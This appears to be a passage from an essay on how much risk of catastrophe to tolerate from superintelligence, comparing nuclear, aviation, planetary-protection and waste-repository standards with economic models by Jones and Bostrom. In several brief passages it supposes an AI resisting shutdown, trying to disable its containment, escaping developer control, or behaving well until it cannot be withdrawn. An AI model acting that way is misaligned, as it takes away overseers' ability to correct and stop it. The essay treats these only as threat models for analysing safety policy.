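Ladkin notes that the standard sets these numbers for random failures of a complete safety function, including its hardware, and has no explicit numerical requirement of this kind for software. Daniels and Tudor think engineers should not give software a failure rate. One of their examples is a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, so it works perfectly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, defends using probabilities because people don't know when the circumstances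 that trigger a fault will arise. He is right that a probability can express this uncertainty, but someone who didn't know about the counter would be most confident just before the program failed.

#### Sizewell B and aviation

Littlewood gives two examples of reliability requirements. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, while aircraft flight controls may fail at most once in a billion flight hours. We can't tell which requirement is stricter without knowing how often the reactor needs to shut down, even though the aviation figure is a million times smaller.

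Suppose the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. The software would fail about once in 1,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is over a hundred times the aviation limit. But the plant also has a simpler hard-wired system, and in Littlewood and Rushby's cautious example, the chance that both systems fail is two in 100,000 per demand. That gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, about twice the aviation limit. If the reactor needed to shut down only once in ten years, this rate would be about a quarter of the aviation limit.

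If both shutdown systems fail, the containment building may still protect the public, whereas a catastrophic failure of the flight controls usually destroys the aircraft. Sizewell's requirement is also much easier to check, because testing it takes thousands of simulated demands instead of billions of hours.

A company could set a limit of this kind for the mechanism that shuts down a misbehaving AI system, and could test the mechanism thousands of times. But if the system resisted shutdown, the real emergency might be very different from the tests.

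### Accidental nuclear explosions

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the US military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon explodes by accident. For each weapon, before launch or before the crew starts to arm it, the limits are:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling
- one in a million per accident or other abnormal exposure, such as a fire or a plane crash

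The lifetime limit of one in a billion per weapon is far stricter than the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives a weapon's lifetime as up to 30 years or more. Thirty years is about 263,000 hours, so the aviation limit would allow about 263,000 times as much risk over the same period.

#### How Walske chose the numbers

The military had earlier tried to base its limits on natural disasters. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a study that assumed Americans would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as comparable earthquakes and other disasters. The study recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for the less powerful atomic bombs.

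By the late 1960s, people disagreed about what such probabilities meant. Some calculated the chance of an explosion given an accident, while others included the chance of the accident. It was also unclear whether a limit applied to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a lifetime.

Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts how Walske dealt with this. Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical systems. A typical requirement at the time was a one in a million chance of accidental detonation, with no unit. Walske worried that people would read it as a limit per weapon and multiply it by the roughly 10,000 weapons in the stockpile:

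10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 1 in 100

That was politically unacceptable. Sandia's designers explained that they had meant one in a million *per accident*. Walske and the Sandia staff he consulted kept that figure for accidents and chose a limit a thousand times stricter for normal conditions:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 1 in 100,000

Stevens thought this total was probably acceptable. The limit for one weapon came from a judgement about the whole stockpile. This is a better model for AI than taking a limit for one aircraft part and assuming that the total is tolerable.

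However, the total leaves out accidents. Wolfgang counts 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. If each had involved one weapon that exactly met the accident limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about three in 100,000, or three times the total for normal conditions. Some of the accidents involved four or five weapons. A limit per accident also doesn't make accidents rarer. The US took a separate step to reduce them in 1968, when it stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after one crashed in Greenland.

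A limit on the chance of catastrophe *given a flaw* in an AI system would likewise do nothing to make flaws rarer.

#### How engineers show that a weapon is safe

Walske reported in his letter that weapon designers expected the new limits to add no time or cost, which suggests they thought their designs already met the limits. They had little evidence for that belief, because too few weapons had been in accidents for anyone to calculate a probability from the record, and the possible accidents were too varied to list.

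Sandia's engineers began testing how fire and impact affected the parts, and the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and switches closed when they were supposed to stay open. The engineers kept a room of burned circuit boards to show visiting officials.

They then developed a design that does not depend on predicting the accident. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that cause detonation. A switch called a *strong link* lets the arming signal through only if it receives a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and it locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that is designed to fail early. In a fire, it melts well before the barriers and the strong link fail.

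Engineers reach a failure rate of one in a million by combining two safety subsystems that each fail no more than once in 1,000 times. Three such subsystems give a rate of one in a billion. Wolfgang explains that testing a single subsystem to one in a million would use up far more parts than the programme would ever make.

As in aviation, the multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. In 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and only the fourth, a single switch, prevented an explosion. The accident came before the new design, which only half of the weapons in the stockpile had as late as 1990.

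People preparing for superintelligence can't list every way it might go wrong either, so the weak link is an attractive idea. The AI equivalent would be a system that loses its dangerous abilities before it can get past its safeguards. A weak link works because its material melts at a predictable temperature, but developers don't know of any property of an AI model that is as predictable.

### A budget for contaminating Mars

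In the 1960s scientists worried that microbes from Earth would spread on Mars before anyone had looked for life there. In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman proposed that the total risk of contaminating Mars before scientists had completed 1,200 experiments on its surface should be no more than one in 1,000.

According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, Sagan and Coleman expected 60 landers, plus 30 spacecraft that would orbit Mars or fly past it. They gave half the budget to each group. Nobody planned to sterilise the orbiters and flybys, so a crash by any of them counted as contamination. The limit on the chance of a crash was therefore:

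0.0005 / 30 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per spacecraft

For landers, Sagan and Coleman guessed that a microbe released on the surface would have a one in 100 chance of surviving and spreading. With 60 landers, the limit on the chance of releasing a living microbe would be:

0.0005 / (60 × 0.01) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴ per lander

Their published limit for landers was stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁴. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written for NASA after a meeting in December 1965, attributed this to their formula's assumption that only about one experiment in ten would both work and find suitable conditions. Completing 1,200 experiments would therefore take roughly 740 landers, a number the critique called unrealistic. It also found a logarithm error that had made both published limits two to three times too loose.

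By then the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, had adopted similar limits, including a one in 10,000 chance of a living organism being aboard a lander. According to the critique's calculations, with 30 landers and 30 other spacecraft, the limit for landers could be nearly 20 times looser for the same total risk. The limit for a single mission thus depended on the forecast number of missions as much as on how much people cared about Mars.

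#### Sterilising a lander

Engineers could meet the limit by heating the lander. If a certain temperature kills 90% of the microbes in a time D, heating for a time t reduces N microbes to:

N × 10^(−t/D)

The critique's worst case was a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil, which would contain about two trillion spores. Heating it for 15 times D would meet the budget.

Each additional D cuts the risk tenfold, so a very strict limit requires only a little more treatment than a strict one. The calculation depends on the same trend continuing down to a small fraction of one expected microbe, an assumption questioned in the critique. AI developers have no comparable treatment. Nobody has shown that an extra week of safety training reduces the chance of a fatal flaw by any fixed factor.

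#### Why COSPAR gave up the calculation

The weakest part of the calculation was the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars. Estimates of that chance made between 1964 and 1978 varied by up to ten orders of magnitude. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) reports that each member of the COSPAR study group gave a best guess for every quantity used to set the limit for landers, so the limit was based on credences.

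Sagan and his co-authors were replying to critics who thought the danger negligible and wanted looser standards. They argued that the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to relax the standards, and they refused to treat a small risk as zero when the stakes were very high. They calculated that one microbe dividing once a month could make microbes as dense in Martian soil as they are in Earth's in less than ten years, if nothing else limited its growth.

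For years, COSPAR set a total limit of one in 1,000 on the probability of contaminating each planet, but it stopped using probabilities as its central concept in 1984. It now sorts missions by destination and type and sets rules for each category. For example, a lander that isn't looking for life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Engineers can estimate the number of spores from samples, although standard methods miss most kinds of microbe.

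Like these categories, AI companies' capability thresholds replace a probability that nobody can estimate with something people can test. Both also depend on the assumptions behind the test. A spore limit, for example, controls the risk only if the scientists who set it were roughly right about how well microbes grow on Mars.

### Dividing a budget among AI attempts

A government could set a total budget for superintelligence in the same way. Suppose it accepts a one in 1,000 chance that any attempt ever ends in catastrophe, and expects 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, each may have a risk of about:

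10⁻³ / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000

That is within the strictest band for failure on demand in IEC 61508, and 2,000 times lower than a 10% estimate.

As with Mars, the limit depends on the forecast. The table shows what happens if companies make 100 attempts, whatever the government expected.

| Attempts expected | Limit for each attempt | Total risk if there are 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% |
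| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |

A government can protect itself by planning for more attempts than it expects. In *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968) say that 60 missions to Mars might *ultimately* be needed, so the planners seem to have done this deliberately. The government could also keep part of the budget in reserve and release it only as attempts succeed.

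The shares can be unequal. *Planetary Quarantine* reports that the method for dividing the allowance among US missions generally favoured orbiters and flybys over landers. Orbiters and flybys could often stay within their allocation by using very reliable guidance, without expensive decontamination. Sagan and his co-authors wanted particular care with the first landings, because so little was known about Mars. By the same reasoning, the first attempt at superintelligence would get a smaller share than later ones, unless its success would make later ones unnecessary.

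Someone also has to divide the risk budget. COSPAR's covered all spacefaring nations, and each received a fraction. Even so, one of the papers that Sagan and his co-authors answered argued for abandoning the standard, partly because Soviet spacecraft might already have contaminated Mars. That argument has some force for Mars, where the damage might already be done without anyone knowing. It has much less force for superintelligence, because if everyone survives a rival's reckless attempt, the next attempt can still kill them.

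### Bringing Martian material to Earth

Spacecraft could also bring contamination back to Earth. In 2012 a study group of the European Science Foundation proposed that missions returning samples from Mars should have less than a one in a million chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle into the Earth's environment.

This is the closest of these precedents to the transition because it applies to a single mission, the harm might be irreversible, and everyone on Earth would bear the risk, as with the particle colliders.

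The limit is a hundred times looser than Russell's limit for a single year, but it applies to the *release* of a particle, which would probably be harmless. If a released particle had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, which seems high, the limit would allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per mission.

An AI regulator could similarly limit the chance that a dangerous model escapes its developer's control, without estimating what the model would do next. That would make sense while most escapes would be survivable. If a superintelligence escaped, the chance of catastrophe might be close to one, and a one-in-a-million limit on escape would then be almost the same as a one-in-a-million limit on catastrophe.

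### Nuclear waste over 10,000 years

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits leaks from nuclear waste repositories over a fixed period of 10,000 years. Its rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR § 191.13* (2013), requires the total release over that period to have:

- less than a one in 10 chance of exceeding a set quantity of radioactive material
- less than a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that quantity

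The EPA explained in the Federal Register in 1985 that it had set the quantities so that waste from 100,000 tonnes of reactor fuel would cause no more than 1,000 early deaths from cancer in 10,000 years. It used models to estimate that well-built repositories would cause between about ten and a little over a hundred deaths. It also estimated that the uranium ore would have caused between 10 and 100,000 deaths if nobody had mined it. The limit of 1,000 is in the middle of that range, counting in powers of ten.

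The EPA chose 10,000 years because that is long enough to distinguish good repositories from bad ones, but short enough that major geological changes are unlikely. The period therefore reflects how far ahead analysts can predict. The agency also warned against treating the rule as a precedent for how much risk people may impose on future generations.

The rule sets no limit on releases with less than a one in 1,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. The EPA saw no benefit in regulating the consequences of such unlikely events, such as new volcanoes. In guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency lets analysts ignore any kind of event with less than a one in 10,000 chance over those 10,000 years. This may be reasonable for waste, since even a large leak has limited effects. For extinction, the same rule would exempt risks up to 100,000 times higher than Russell's limit for a year.

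#### Evidence without proof

The EPA asks for a "reasonable expectation" that a repository will meet the limits, based on computer models of what might happen to it. The agency accepts that proof "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". A related rule, which J. J. Keller reproduces, requires 95% statistical confidence that the average of the simulated results meets the limits. More simulations can provide that confidence but can't show that the model is right.

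The EPA therefore added requirements that apply "no matter how promising" the calculations look:

- Repositories must have several types of barrier, both natural and engineered.
- Operators must monitor the site after disposal, but their calculations may not rely on anyone actively controlling it for more than 100 years.
- Permanent markers and records must warn later generations.
- It must remain possible to remove most of the waste for a reasonable period.

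Although burying waste is a single decision, the EPA requires engineers to keep it reversible for a while so that people can correct a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

### How well these standards fit the transition

| Standard | Single event? | Irreversible? | Who bears the risk? | How do people show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B software: 10⁻³ per demand | no, demands recur | not by itself, because there are backups | people near the plant | testing and review of the design |
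| Nuclear weapons: 10⁻⁶ per accident | each accident is, but accidents recur | yes for the victims | people nearby, or many more if it starts a war | fail-safe design and tests of the parts |
| Contaminating Mars: 10⁻³ in total | no, a limited series | probably | science, and any life on Mars | heating, and later spore counts |
| Martian particle on Earth: 10⁻⁶ | yes, for each mission | possibly | everyone | containment |
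| Waste repository: 10⁻³ for a large leak | one decision, then a long exposure | partly | future generations | computer models and multiple barriers |

In every case in the last column, engineers show compliance by testing parts of the problem, such as a switch in a fire or microbes in an oven, and calculating the rest. None of them relies only on a long record of the event itself. This is encouraging for AI, because engineers have sometimes justified a strict limit without hundreds of practice runs. But they knew which parts mattered and had reliable physical theories about them, which AI researchers still lack.

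These standards also mostly concern hazards that don't try to escape. Walske's limits cover component malfunctions, and Sandia treats theft and unauthorised use as separate problems from safety. The EPA's calculations for waste include people who drill into a repository by accident. A microbe may survive the oven, but it won't try to switch it off. A misaligned superintelligence might try to disable the barrier containing it, so tests of the barrier alone would not show how likely the barrier was to fail.

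The requirement to keep waste removable is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require a probability estimate. Developers could make sure they are still able to withdraw a new system, and avoid making hospitals, power grids or armies dependent on it until they have watched it for some time. This would delay the point when the transition can't be undone and give people more time to find mistakes. It would help less against a system that behaved well until it could no longer be withdrawn.

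## How the size of the loss and the alternatives change the tolerance

An engineering limit on failure rates reflects what people could lose, what risks they face anyway and what they gain. The aviation limit suits accidents that kill a few hundred people at most, in an industry where the accident rate is known and the benefit is travel. Applying the same limit to superintelligence would carry over those assumptions, even though superintelligence could kill everyone alive and might also lead to cures for most diseases.

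### From 200 passengers to 8.3 billion people

Suppose an airliner has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. On a two-hour flight, the chance that its systems cause a catastrophe is 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in five million. With 200 people aboard, the expected number of deaths is 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 200, or 4 × 10⁻⁵.

To extend this to an event that would kill all 8.3 billion people, we can hold constant either each person's risk or the expected number of deaths.

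| What stays the same | Allowed probability of the event | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1,700 |
| Expected deaths | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two limits differ by a factor of about 40 million, the world's population divided by the number of passengers. Under the first limit, everyone is as safe as they would be on the plane. Under the second, the expected number of deaths is no higher than for the flight.

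Safety engineers distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who proposed reactor targets in 1981. Starr thought democratic governments used a mix of the two. Governments can combine them fairly easily for a plane or a reactor, but for extinction the two measures give such different results that a compromise could be almost any number.

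Russell's limit for extinction is ten to a hundred times stricter than his limit for a meltdown. If both limits allowed the same expected deaths, a meltdown would have to kill between 83 million and 830 million people. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. For a meltdown that killed 10,000 people, the extinction limit would have to be 830,000 times stricter to keep expected deaths equal.

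Russell's factor makes more sense for individual risk. If a meltdown had a 1% to 10% chance of killing somebody who lived next to the plant, then under his limits everyone on Earth would face about the same risk of being killed by AI as that neighbour faces from the reactor.

### Kent's criterion

Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) raises the same problem with the collider safety bounds. CERN physicists had put the risk of catastrophe from RHIC at no more than two in 100 million over ten years, a bound they called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound in Brookhaven's review gave 60,000.

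Kent's argument relies on two standard assumptions in risk analysis, that a gamble is at least as bad as suffering its average loss for certain and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Under these assumptions, a collider whose risk equals the CERN physicists' upper bound is at least as bad as one certain to kill 120 people, and Kent thought no government would have authorised such a collider. The leader of the CERN group told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population.

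The CERN group also wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk equaled their bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

To find an acceptable level, Kent used British policy on buried nuclear waste, which told operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million per year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five as typical:

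10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Kent concluded that the risk of a global catastrophe should be well below this. He then included future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives a century, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Counting the same future lives would reduce the airliner's figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10⁻²².

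Kent acknowledged that the second step was controversial. The first is also weaker than it looks, because the British policy limited the risk to each person in the most exposed group. Someone who kept individual risk constant could cite the same policy to accept a one in a million risk per year for everyone on Earth, a billion times more than Kent allows.

He also answered several objections:

- **The criterion ignores benefits.** Kent partly agreed. A collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But its supporters would then have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, instead of calling the risk negligible.
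- **The criterion would stop progress.** Kent replied that nobody had shown which activities it would stop. He thought more research before RHIC started could almost certainly have tightened its bounds.
- **Asteroids are worse.** Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is below the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent pointed out that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years anyway, yet an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that the deaths were lost among all the others.

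Russell's suggestion that AI should be no more dangerous than asteroids is a version of this test, so Kent's reply applies to it too. The objection about benefits is the most serious one for superintelligence. Delaying a physics experiment by a few years means losing some knowledge, but delaying a technology that could cure diseases also means that more people die.

### Copying the rule instead of the number

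Under the American safety goals for reactors, a plant may add at most 0.1% to certain risks that people already face. We can apply this ratio to extinction instead of copying the absolute risk it gives for reactors, but then we need to know the existing risk of extinction.

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, which almost rules it out. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be:

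exp(−200,000 / 87,000) ≈ 10%

The natural risk is therefore probably below one in 87,000 per year. A thousandth of that is one in 87 million, or about 10⁻⁸ per year. This is very close to Russell's limit, but only by coincidence, since he didn't calculate his limit as a fraction of the background risk.

The reactor goals compare a plant's risk with the risk from all other accidents, including car crashes, so a similar goal for superintelligence should include human-made dangers in the comparison. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, in the next century. He gave one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, one in 50 for other human-made dangers, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. If these risks are independent,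 they combine to 8.7% per century, or about one in 1,100 per year.

| Background risk | Per year | 0.1% of it, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids alone, as Kent estimates them | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ |
| All natural causes, Ord's estimate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| All natural causes, likely upper limit | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Human-made causes other than AI, Ord's estimates | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

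The fraction is also a choice. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a target from Starr of about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Using that fraction would make every limit in the last column ten times looser.

The rule in the last row would, perversely, let AI become more dangerous if engineered pandemics became more likely. A reactor's owner can do little about car crashes, but an AI company whose models helped people make biological weapons would raise the limit on its own risk.

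These limits are all rates. A reactor adds risk every year it runs, so it is reasonable to compare that risk with the yearly background risk. The transition happens only once, so applying such a limit to it still requires choosing a period.

We can avoid this problem by comparing two probabilities for the same period. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten. The rule would allow a thousandth of the 8.7% risk from other human-made causes, so his estimate for AI is about 1,100 times that limit, however the risk is distributed within the century.

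### How much risk faster growth is worth

The reactor rule does not depend on how useful a plant is. Economists often start with the benefit and ask how much risk it justifies, which can directly give an acceptable probability for a single event.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats adopting advanced AI as a gamble. With probability δ, everyone dies at once. Otherwise, people become richer much faster and may also live longer. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare after a successful adoption, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − δ)U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

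δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. The level of risk that is tolerable depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
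|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, today's average consumption provides six-sevenths of the maximum welfare that consumption can provide. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would provide about half of that anyway, after discounting. The other half is the 7.1% in the table. When γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

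Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years of life don't lose value in this way. In another of Jones's examples, a planner who counts all years of life equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. Giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

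Jones also considers a risk that continues for as long as people use the AI. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and γ equal to 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and has a one in three chance of ending humanity. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", and because such a small change in the risk changes the result from 40 years of use to none, the model gives little guidance without a good estimate of the danger.

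Even the strictest figure in the table, 1.9%, is almost 100,000 times the systems risk on a two-hour flight. But Jones's cutoff is a break-even point, the risk at which the gamble is no better than having no AI. Aviation limits are much stricter than break-even. Jones's value for a year of life is based on valuing a whole life at around $10 million. At that value, a traveller who would gain $1,000 from a flight, after paying for the ticket, breaks even at a one in 10,000 chance of dying, which is 500 times the systems risk. No regulator would certify an aircraft with that risk, because manufacturers can build a much safer one at a reasonable price.

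A break-even figure is a sensible limit only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit. Jones leaves out safety research and says it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. After Houlden corrected a coding error in 2025, the results included cases where some pause was best.

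### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about delay. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ageing and disease.

Even Kent's way of counting deaths can justify a large risk. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would end death, getting it a day earlier would save about as many lives as we would expect to lose from a two in 100,000 risk of extinction. That risk is about four billion times the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ derived from the airliner.

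Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

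If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. If people also valued each future year 3% less than the one before, the 97% would fall to about 44%.

The choice between now and never makes the case for launching look stronger than it is, because people could wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe falls at a continuous rate r. (An improvement of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.) If the initial risk is p₀, the best time to wait is:

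t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

It follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety improves by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait would be 9.4 years. The option of waiting therefore reduces the acceptable risk from 97% to 19% without changing the size of the benefit. If ordinary medicine reduced the death rate to m₁ before the launch, the numerator would be zero, and no risk would be worth taking for longer life alone.

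In a more detailed version of his analysis, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists but before its full release, because researchers can then test the actual system. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. This advice depends on tests revealing how the system would behave after its release, which Yudkowsky disputes in his argument about the first critical try. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as by pushing development into military programmes or to less careful countries, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

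#### If the aim is humanity's survival

We can adapt Bostrom's formula for somebody who cares only about whether humanity survives. Individual deaths are then no longer a cost of waiting. The cost is the yearly chance h that something else destroys humanity first. On the hopeful assumption that a successful superintelligence would end all such dangers, h replaces m₀, m₁ becomes zero, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

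p = h/(h + r)

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Launch at this risk, for longer lives today | For survival, with Ord's human-made risks | For survival, with the likely upper limit on natural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.86% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.13% | 0.0017% |

This is one way to turn a yearly rate into a tolerance for a single event. When h is small, p is about h/r, the background rate multiplied by an exposure of 1/r years. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the exposure is about nine and a half years, in which time the risk would fall by almost two-thirds. If there were no nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics and the only other danger were asteroids, at one in a billion per year, the tolerance would be about one in 100 million, and Russell's number would be about right for a single transition.

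Uncomfortably, the formula allows more risk when researchers are worse at making AI safe, because waiting achieves less. It also assumes steady progress, which nobody has measured. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that if danger depends only on the level of technology, moving through the dangerous levels faster reduces the total risk. That result does not cover a step risk like the transition.

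### Whose lives count and who agrees

Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Under his formula, if safety improves by 10% a year, someone with five years to live should accept a risk of about 65%, and someone with 60 years left only about 13%. This difference is lost in an average, and the people with 60 years left cannot wait for a later launch if the others launch first.

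The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient agrees to the operation and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that an average person offered a life of 1,000 years would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return. This is a guess that a survey could test.

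Bostrom answered a similar objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that one can analyse a patient's options and still leave the decision to the patient. This is fair, but it means his cutoffs describe what might be in people's interests, not what anyone may impose on them.

In *Science* in 1969, Starr compared the death rates of activities people choose, such as skiing and hunting, with those of risks they can't easily avoid, such as living with electric power. He concluded that the public accepts roughly a thousand times more risk when it is voluntary. The factor is rough because Starr inferred what people accept from the risks they already live with. Airline passengers choose to fly, so dividing the flight's risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ by a thousand would give a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a risk imposed on everyone.

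Khlaaf and Myers West stress another part of Starr's view, that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They object to AI companies and safety organisations deciding for themselves how much risk is tolerable. By this standard, Russell and Bostrom could advise the people who set the limit but could not set it themselves.

Critics of Bostrom's paper also objected that it leaves out future generations. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might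 ever live.

Some evidence suggests that the public doesn't give extinction special weight either. Another commenter cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction "uniquely bad" when asked in the most straightforward way. This is close to the question Kent thought should decide whether his limit is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²², which is whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. But a person can think extinction is no worse than the death of almost everyone and still refuse a 19% chance of it. A majority vote to go ahead would not make the risk voluntary for those who voted against it, because they couldn't opt out the way people who are afraid of flying can choose not to fly.
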